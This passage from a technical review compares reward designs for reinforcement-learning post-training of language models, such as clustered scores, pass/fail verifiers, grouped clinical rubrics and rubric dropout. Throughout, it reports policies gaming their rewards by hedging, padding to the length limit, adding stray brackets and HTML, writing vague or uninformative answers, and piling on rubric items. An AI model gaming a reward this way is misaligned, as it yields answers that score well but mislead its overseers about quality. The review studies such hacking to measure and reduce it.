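where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 points and the threshold 0.8.

If every score has an uncertainty of 2 points, seven answers to the Wimbledon question form two clusters. The upper cluster contains Novak Djokovic (−1.3), Barbora Strýcová (−1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2), and the lower contains Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4), Jack Sock (−18.8), Robert Farah (−19.3) and Martina Hingis (−21.9). The policy no longer earns more for Djokovic than for Hsieh, and Farah no longer ranks below Sock. However, Cabal and Farah both won titles, and they now earn the same as Sock and Hingis, who didn't. Hsieh and Cabal would share a cluster if they were the only two answers (the probability is 0.84), but Djokovic and Cabal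 are too far apart for all of them to merge.

With two clusters, GRPO treats the ranks exactly like pass and fail. With one cluster, the question gives no training signal at all.

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the method without training, on benchmark questions that can have several right answers. They compared it with raw scores and with the crude cutoff at each question's median score. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent.

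| Reward model | Raw scores | Median cutoff | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The median cutoff raises specificity but loses about a third of discriminative ability, because it always passes about half of the answers, however many are right. If a quarter are right, the cutoff passes a third of the wrong answers even when the ranking is perfect, which limits discriminative ability to two thirds.

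Clustering loses much less on this measure, but its loss is larger on a stricter one, which counts the questions where every right answer scores above every wrong one. For GRM, that share fell from 83 percent with raw scores to 35 percent after clustering, because a question fails if even one right answer shares a cluster with a wrong one. For Skywork V1, it fell from 99 to about 75 percent.

The method also needs a margin and threshold tuned for each reward model, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose using 13 handwritten questions. Clustering made GRPO training take about 15 percent longer.

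### A planted preference for hedging

To see whether clustering reduces reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models with a known flaw. They sorted answers to precise instructions by whether each one followed the instructions and whether it hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most training pairs contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same tone. In the rest, which made up 10 percent of one dataset and 20 percent of another, the two answers were equally correct but the hedged one was labelled as better.

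The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was then trained on raw scores, on clusters, or on scores with the extreme 20 percent clipped. Clipping narrows the range of the reward but leaves it continuous. Each condition had three runs.

| Hedging pairs | Raw scores | Clipped scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Task success rose, then slipped | Task success held up well | Task success held up |
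| 20% | Task success rose, then fell as hedging took over | Task success suffered badly | Task success held up, with a modest rise in hedging |

On a riddle in the test prompts, the policy trained for 32 steps on raw scores from the 20 percent dataset said the answer was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112 it was adding "possibly" to sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clusters said plainly that the answer was a casino, and its responses at steps 64 and 112 were identical.

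This is good evidence that clustering can suppress a small, stable preference that the policy would otherwise exploit. The setup suits the method, though, because the planted preference mostly distinguishes between equally good answers. The riddle answer may also have stayed the same either because the policy had settled on a good answer, or because its answers had started to fall into a single cluster and it had stopped learning from questions like this one.

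### Four public reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the same policy on the four public reward models without planting anything. Half of the 60,000 prompts were mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half came from real chats. They used two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model and ran each condition three times. They tested the policies on instruction following (IFEval) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH). Across the four reward models and two penalty strengths, these three tests give 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards.

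Clustering clearly beat raw scores in ten of the 24 comparisons, and raw scores never clearly beat clustering. In the other 14, the error bars overlapped (they extend one standard deviation either way). If clustering made no difference, only about one comparison in 24 would favor it that clearly by chance, so the overall pattern is probably real.

But overlapping bars can hide large differences. These are the MATH scores under the stronger penalty, where the starting model scored 47.2:

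| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

In one of the three clustered runs with Skywork V2, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, and the average fell by 18 points. The error bars are so wide that they overlap with almost any result, so this drop doesn't count as a regression. Clustered ArmoRM had the same failure on MATH under the weaker penalty, as did some runs on raw scores.

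Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, by about 24 points, but the clustered policy still ended up slightly worse than the starting model. Results were similar for GRM under the weaker penalty, where the policy got 39.5 with raw scores and 45.9 with clusters, both below the starting model. With Skywork V1, where the policy improved under both rewards, clustering added only 0.7 points. On MATH, clustering seems to have helped mostly by limiting the damage from a bad reward.

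### Winning or losing against a reference answer

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to reply with empathy. They fine-tuned one of their reward models, WorldPM-72B, on pairs of replies in which the better reply was usually longer. The reward model picked the better reply in 98 percent of held-out pairs, but it failed as a training reward because the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps.

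In the first of two changes to the reward, Zhang and colleagues replaced the raw score with the model's estimated probability that the reply beats a fixed reference reply. Hacking began after roughly 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The change affected what the judge compares, not the resolution of the scale.

The second change was to round that probability to a win or a loss, which does isolate scale resolution. The rounded reward performed better than the unrounded one and delayed hacking, but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the delay. The result also comes from a single reward model with one dominant flaw, in one kind of conversation.

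A delay is roughly what one would expect from rounding. Padding that raises a reply's win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 no longer increases the reward, but padding that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 now increases the reward by the full difference between a loss and a win. The policy can still gain reward from length, but only when the probability is near the rounding threshold.

Limiting a reward to two values was not enough to prevent hacking in the same work. Zhang and colleagues also trained two versions of a separate judge that gave a pass/fail verdict on whether a reply sounded human. One version received only the reply, and the other also received the conversation. The first was about 91 percent accurate on both ordinary test cases and hard cases collected from earlier hacking. The second was 89 percent accurate on the ordinary cases but only 31 percent on the hard ones. Yet the policy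 badly exploited the first judge by writing natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation, and only the second was usable in training. Both judges gave pass/fail verdicts, so the difference came from their inputs.

A five-level scale didn't prevent hacking either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answers to grade-school math problems and rated responses from 1 to 5. The ratings rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, because the policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Penalizing drift from the starting model prevented the most severe hacking, and so did gradient regularization, a different constraint on training. If superfluous brackets can earn a 5 from such a weak judge, they could presumably also earn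 a "yes" on a yes-or-no scale.

### One verdict on all the facts

The strongest results for a pass/fail reward come from work on factual errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user requests. They collected up to ten web pages for each request in advance. During training, a 32-billion-parameter verifier compared each answer with the most relevant passages. The reward, which they call a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

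They compared it with two finer rewards. One was VeriScore, the share of an answer's factual claims that the retrieved passages support. The other was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for the larger model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to open-ended requests over a baseline's.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
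|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and barely affected chat quality. VeriScore also reduced errors, but partly because the policy wrote vague, trivially true statements or added irrelevant true facts. The smaller model showed the same pattern. False claims in its long answers fell from 66.2 percent to 46.9 percent under VeriScore and to 37.7 percent under the binary reward.

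The reference score looks fair. OpenAI models, rather than the training verifier, extracted and checked the claims in long answers. They scored each answer by its share of correct claims, which is closer to VeriScore than to the binary reward.

However, the two rewards differ in more than scale. VeriScore checks each claim separately for support, while the binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Two further variants help separate these differences.

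In the first experiment, the same verifier received nearly the same instructions but rated its confidence that the answer contained no error from 0 to 10. The policy learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. This is the cleanest test of scale resolution in the work, and it favors the coarse scale. The instructions allowed an error-free answer to score 8, 9 or 10, so GRPO could reward one error-free answer over another.

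The second variant turned VeriScore into pass/fail with a cutoff at 0.5. This reward remained sensitive to style, and chat quality still suffered. The cutoff may be part of the problem, since an answer can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported, whereas a single contradiction fails an answer under Chen and colleagues' binary reward. They conclude that their reward works both because it is binary and because it judges the answer as a whole.

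The binary reward can also be exploited by answers that say almost nothing, since they contain little that could be contradicted. Even "I don't know" gets full marks. With a weak penalty for drift, the policy started writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. Changing the number of score levels wouldn't fix the problem, because it comes from a rubric gap: the reward doesn't check whether an answer is informative.

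With a suitable penalty, the shorter answers were mostly an improvement. The larger model's biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22 to 40 percent.

### When every answer gets the same score

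The main practical objection to pass/fail rewards is that they often give GRPO no learning signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives several examples from failed and nearly abandoned runs. In one, the task was so hard that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight answers per question, and about 70 percent of the steps had no signal. Verma had drafted the order to stop that run before noticing that the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning.

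This problem can get worse as the policy improves. A policy that passes half the time gets the same verdict on all eight answers for fewer than 1 percent of questions, but one that passes 98 percent of the time does so for 85 percent. Easy questions therefore stop contributing to training once the policy almost always passes them, and the hardest ones may never contribute. Verma recommends logging the share of groups with identical scores. A flat reward curve can mean that the policy has learned what it can or that the reward no longer distinguishes its answers.

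Verma suggests partial credit as a remedy, so that a near miss earns more than a wild guess. However, in one of the runs, a search agent earned partial credit for the overlap between its answer and the correct one, and its reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The score was a simple calculation, so a finer scale can lead to hacking even without a language model as judge.

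Verma sensibly distinguishes between kinds of partial credit. If the task is to locate an object in an image, the overlap between the predicted and true regions is almost the goal itself. Word overlap is a looser proxy, because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong. A finer scale is useful when each step up requires a better answer, which depends more on the task than on the number of levels.

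### Less hacking or slower learning

Coarse rewards might reduce hacking partly because they train the policy more slowly. Gao and colleagues measured curves in which true quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. A policy that has moved half as far after the same number of steps may look less hacked only because it hasn't reached the decline yet. A fair comparison would use policies that have moved equally far or gained equally in true quality.

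Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretizing rewards may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach. Slower learning could explain the result of their hedging experiment, since a slower policy could maintain its performance until the run ends and decline later. It could also explain the ArmoRM and GRM results on MATH, because learning less from a harmful reward is an advantage.

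The experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. They count how many training samples the policy sees before hacking begins, and slower learning would also raise that count. When every reply in a group beats the reference, the rounded reward gives the policy no signal, so some of the delay could come from samples it learned nothing from.

Chen and colleagues provide the best control for slower learning, although they didn't design it as one. They typically trained with the binary reward for 2,000 steps, but stopped training with VeriScore after 1,000 to limit the damage to other abilities. Even with the longer training, the policy with the binary reward made fewer factual errors and kept its chat quality, so slower learning can't explain its advantage. Slower learning could still explain part of the difference between the binary reward and the variant with ratings from 0 to 10,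 which changed little besides the scale. They plotted factual errors against chat quality for that variant, which is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one verifier and one task.

The group statistics that Verma recommends would make a stricter test fairly easy to run. Under GRPO, a pass/fail reward still produces full-sized updates whenever a group contains both passes and failures, so any slowdown should come mainly from groups in which every response gets the same score. Researchers could count the groups with differing scores under each reward and compare the policies after equal numbers of them.

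## Training experiments that regroup, add or drop criteria

Developers can also change the rubric itself by having the judge score several criteria together, writing more or fewer criteria, or leaving some out at random during training. Most experiments with these changes report only the trained model's benchmark results. A few also track a reference score, which makes it possible to tell real improvement from reward hacking.

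### Sums, holistic scores and plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards from the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. They compared the weighted checklist sum, a holistic score given with the rubric in view, and a plain rating given without a rubric. Training on the holistic score worked best overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues consider the weighted sum easier to interpret, but warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

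A smaller experiment helps explain the gain over plain ratings. Every reward was a single grade from 1 to 10 for the whole answer, so the scale and the scoring unit stayed the same.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

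Showing the judge a list of criteria added about 8 points, and basing that list on a good answer added another 4. Comparing a checklist with a bare rating therefore mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the information in the criteria.

The experiments measured performance but not hacking. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, and HealthBench is a weighted checklist. A policy that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly, or to mention more items, would do well both in training and on HealthBench. The gain on GPQA does not have this problem, but it is much smaller.

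*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the scoring unit. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored either the whole answer or each checklist item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, the starting model scored 78.1. Training on whole-answer scores lowered this to 76.1, while training on checklist scores raised it to 84.1. The scale was the same, but the checklist also added information, and small programs helped check items such as letter counts. On AlpacaEval, a conventional reward model did better than the checklist by a wide margin.

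In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added one maximum-weight requirement to every checklist, which prohibited off-topic material and an unsuitable tone. The optimization pressure in these experiments was fairly mild, because the policy learned from pairs of answers sampled once before training and never had its new answers scored.

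### One clinical checklist scored in several ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the best evidence on the scoring unit, because some of its comparisons keep every criterion word for word. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions that typically had 20 to 30 criteria each, then measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

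Doubao-mini scored the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures. On the physicians' criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), though it did worse on complex answers.

The main alternative to the weighted sum, called ProRubric, turns each checklist into two to five groups. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups, each with the combined weight of its members:

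- recognizing an emergency (59 points)
- possible causes (118)
- expected tests (36)
- clear communication (20)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups the criteria and rewrites each group as a short description ending with a *failure clause*. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge then gives one pass/fail verdict per group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the trained models, so the researchers had another model write the groups in one run. Appropriateness changed by less than 2 points.

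The table shows averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation for appropriateness.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
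| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with most failure clauses removed | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with four levels per group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| One rewritten group, pass/fail | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1. Most of the loss came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, and scoring them holistically recovered nearly 40 percent. Coverage rose in both cases, so the policy did not lose rubric points by answering more appropriately.

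Yet all of these rewards left the policy at least 17 points below the untrained model. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score. Regrouping reduces the harm considerably, but the trained models still answer less appropriately than they did before training.

The group scores are still summed, which probably explains part of the remaining loss. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent. Adding material also still raises the score, and the ProRubric policy's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

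The measured size of the remaining loss depends on the judge. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided. They disagreed about the ProRubric policy, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in only 33 percent of decided pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna preferring it in 80 percent. A judge from the same family as the training judge scored the four-level variant slightly higher on appropriateness than the untrained model (78.7 against 78.0), but that judge probably shares some of the training judge's weaknesses, and its scores tended to favor longer answers.

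### Length, drift and weights

The researchers tested the obvious alternative explanations for the collapse, including answer length. Halving the maximum length under the weighted sum shortened the answers by 42 percent but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. The ProRubric policy wrote longer answers than these and still scored almost 10 points higher, so length alone can't explain the advantage of grouping.

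Length may still explain much of the gap to the untrained model. The shortened answers averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the average for the untrained model's answers. Among the 4-billion-parameter policies trained by reinforcement learning, only those averaging fewer than 5,000 characters scored above 45 on appropriateness.

Those policies had a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table gives appropriateness first and coverage second.

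| Strength of the drift penalty | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

Under the weighted sum, a weak penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and restored almost none of the lost appropriateness. Only the strongest penalty restored it, but at that strength training hardly changed the policy. Under ProRubric, the penalty of 0.01 kept almost half of the coverage gain and brought appropriateness within about 6 points of the untrained model's.

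At the strongest penalty in this table, both policies had the same coverage, but ProRubric's appropriateness was 4.3 points higher. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from learning less of the rubric, which eases the worry that a reward looks safer only because the policy learns more slowly. The advantage at that penalty is fairly small, though, and fell short of the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

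Changing the weights of the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight, and gave criteria that asked for needless tests negative weight. Appropriateness ended at 25.3. Grouping can raise the reward for a hard criterion, and it can also remove the reward for meeting an easy criterion on its own. Tripling a weight does only the first, and it didn't help, so the benefit of grouping more likely comes from the second.

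The edits to untrained answers support this explanation. The weighted sum gave a large reward for merely naming a checklist item, while the reward was between −0.3 and 2.2 points under word-for-word grouping, ProRubric, its four-level variant and the holistic score. After training, all four ended close together, at 34.9 to 36.8. The editing test therefore distinguished the weighted sum from the alternatives but couldn't rank them. The holistic judge also deducted 4.5 points for a needless high-risk test, although no criterion forbade it, so a judge that grades the whole answer can apparently penalize some faults the list omits.

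The medical data alone didn't cause the collapse either. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, each chosen from six samples with the help of a rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). Imitating good answers worked better here than any of the rubric rewards, although the fine-tuned model lost about 5 points on GPQA.

### Does the finer scale matter here?

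These variants also roughly test whether the number of scoring levels matters. When the judge scored the whole answer, appropriateness was 36.9 with a pass/fail verdict and 36.7 with a score from 1 to 10. When it scored groups of criteria, appropriateness was 36.8 with pass/fail verdicts and 36.3 with four levels per group. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs. In this experiment, whether the judge scored criteria separately mattered a lot, but the number of levels hardly mattered.

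The single pass/fail verdict produced ties that left about two thirds of GRPO groups without a training signal, which probably explains the lower coverage. The policy reached the same low appropriateness as ProRubric even though it had fewer useful groups to learn from, so this result gives little support to the idea that a very coarse reward is safer.

Only the comparison between pass/fail and four levels per group changed the scale and nothing else. The 1-to-10 score used the original criteria, while the single pass/fail verdict used a rewritten description. The failure clauses seem to matter less than one might expect, since removing most of them led to a drop of only 2.3 points.

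Adding one well-chosen criterion helped almost as much as regrouping the whole list. The researchers added a requirement that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, close to the 34.9 from grouping. With the criterion added, appropriateness rose to 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under the holistic score. The two changes apparently fix partly different problems, since the new criterion fills a gap in the rubric while grouping changes how much reward the existing criteria give.

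The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so appropriateness is no longer a very independent test. The training judge also applied the criterion crudely: it mainly penalized extra material and was bad at detecting missing advice. It marked 54 percent of untrained answers as failing. That rose to 82 percent when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57 percent when they deleted the key sentence.

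### Science, conversation and writing

The effect of the weighted sum varies greatly by subject. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness, such as addressing the main request first and including only helpful material. The first two columns of numbers show changes from the untrained model. The last column shows how much credit the weighted sum gave, before any training, for naming a checklist item without analysis.

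| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Conversation | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where points are easiest to collect. It also fell in science, where naming an item earned nothing. Science criteria often require a derivation, so the policy had to add real content to gain points. Under the weighted sum, correct but unrequested material still earned 10.8 points, and it made the answers less focused.

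The writing results don't fit this account. Unrequested material earned 18.9 points on writing tasks, yet training improved appropriateness under every reward tested. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

In science, grouping the original criteria added only 2.6 points over the weighted sum and the holistic score added 0.5 to 3.2, while ProRubric's rewritten groups added 7.5. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the judge's difficulty in reaching a verdict when several demanding criteria are joined. That may be right, but science rubrics also averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

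A less focused answer is not always worse. The policy trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9 on ResearchQA, which tests how completely an answer covers a research question, while ProRubric scored 61.1. Someone who wants an exhaustive survey may prefer the longer answer.

### Splitting for the judge, joining for the reward

Splitting compound criteria is the natural remedy for the partial-credit errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also recommends criteria that each cover a single aspect, because they are easier to check. However, splitting adds easy points for a policy to collect. Grouping criteria removes those points but creates larger compound criteria that the judge can misjudge.

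The editing test provides weak evidence of this drawback. When the researchers edited answers so that they only partly satisfied a criterion, the reward rose by 2.2 points under the weighted sum and 3.3 under ProRubric. A paraphrase alone raised either reward by about 1 point, so the 1.1-point difference between the two is small, but it is in the expected direction.

One compromise is to have the judge rule on each criterion separately and have a program award the group's points only if every criterion passes. The grouping formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this procedure, but in the experiments the judge read the whole group and returned one verdict.

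Combining separate verdicts lets the judge's mistakes accumulate. Suppose a group has seven criteria and the judge gets each one wrong 10 percent of the time, independently. A perfect answer then passes the whole group only 48 percent of the time, and an answer that misses one criterion passes about 5 percent of the time. False credit becomes rare, but a perfect answer loses more than half of its reward on average. Under an equally weighted sum, the two answers would average 0.90 and 0.79, so the judge's mistakes would lower a perfect answer's reward much less, but missing a criterion would also reduce the reward only a little.

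*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tries a gentler way of linking criteria. Before training, a graph records which criteria depend on others. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met, the method reduces this to

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product covers the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the criterion applies only when $j$ holds.

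In the bicarbonate example, explaining the partial first dose is worth 4 points and presumably depends on recommending that dose. Suppose the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.9 and the recommendation only 0.1. Under a weighted sum, the explanation gets 3.6 points. A strong prerequisite multiplies that score by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which reduces it to about 1 point.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three times with each reward and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

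| Model | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing prerequisites | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

A strict rule, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, did worse than ignoring the dependencies, although all-or-nothing groups succeeded in the clinical experiments. The difference may be that the strict rule combines separate verdicts, each of which can be wrong, as in the seven-criterion example, while ProRubric's judge considers the group as a whole.

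The gradual method also reduced false credit by 96.5 percent compared with the weighted sum. But the method's own graph defines which credit counts as false, so a large reduction is almost guaranteed. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the method helps, although they don't show how a judge that doesn't use the rubric would score the answers.

### Longer and shorter rubrics

Only one of these experiments deliberately varies rubric size over a wide range. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model search the web for relevant facts and write a rubric for each question. They then trained the model, using the share of criteria its answers met as the reward. They requested rubrics of four different sizes. The table includes the starting model's averages for comparison.

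| Criteria requested per rubric | Research tasks | Knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The second-smallest rubrics gave the lowest research score, 3 points below the starting model. This contradicts Mei and colleagues' claim that research performance improves monotonically with rubric size. Most of the dip in the research score comes from ResearchQA, where the score was 62.2, compared with 70.2 for the smallest rubrics and 71.9 for the largest.

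Compared with the starting model, however, training on the shortest rubrics improved knowledge and reasoning by 4 points and research by almost nothing, while training on the longest did roughly the reverse. Research benchmarks such as ResearchQA reward covering many points, so a policy trained on 40 or 50 criteria may have learned mostly to cover more, which doesn't raise scores on a multiple-choice test.

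These differences are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Each benchmark score comes from at most 400 questions, so sampling error alone is about 2 points at a score near 80 percent. There seems to have been only one training run per rubric size. The actual sizes may also differ from the requested ones, since the rubrics behind the smallest setting appear to have averaged about 10 criteria instead of the requested 5 to 8.

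Mei and colleagues observed reward hacking, but in an experiment that didn't vary rubric size. A 30-billion-parameter model repeatedly wrote new rubrics and trained on them. From the second round to the fourth, its average training reward rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7. The share of answers with a reward of 0 or nearly 1 had already risen from 5 to 20 percent in the third round, when the research score was still 51.1, so extreme rewards may be an early warning. Nobody has shown whether longer rubrics would have delayed or hastened the drop in the research score.

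Gunjal and colleagues found a modest benefit from longer rubrics. Training on only the essential criteria gave a HealthBench score of 34.9, and training on the full rubrics gave 37.2. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8. This score is another measure of coverage with no check for hacking, so it doesn't show whether the extra criteria improved the responses or only gave the model more ways to earn points.

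### Changing the criteria at every step

A policy can exploit a fixed checklist because the same trick earns the same points every time. To prevent this, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a share of the criteria at each training step, choosing at random each time. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 models without dropout, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the proxy score) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the reference score), graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72. In science, the reference score fell much further, from 67.5 near step 200 to about 46 at step 600. By then, every science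 answer ran to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The next table shows the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had started.

| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
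| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in this table, and it barely lowered the reward on the training questions. For the largest model in medicine, the full-rubric reward on those questions was 98.0 without dropout and 97.6 with half the criteria dropped. In all six settings, the stronger judge also rejected a smaller share of the credit with dropout. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. In science, for example, the share of comparison criteria that were satisfied rose from 42 to 56 percent.

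The medical gains are unreliable, however. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. A repeat of the 4-billion-parameter medical run that dropped half the criteria scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training on all the criteria. The large science gains are more convincing, partly because they appeared at both dropout rates.

Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. With dropout, the largest science policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were about equally high. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping early than by using dropout. In science, stopping at the peak without dropout gives a reference score of 67.5, while continuing with dropout gives an average of 57.4.

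Slower learning doesn't seem to explain all of dropout's benefit. When the researchers compared medical policies at the point where the training judge wrongly credited 40 percent of criteria, the reference score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without it. For science policies, compared at 35 percent, the scores were 52.5 with dropout and 50.8 without it. The difference also persisted when the researchers extended training from about 1.3 passes through the data to two.

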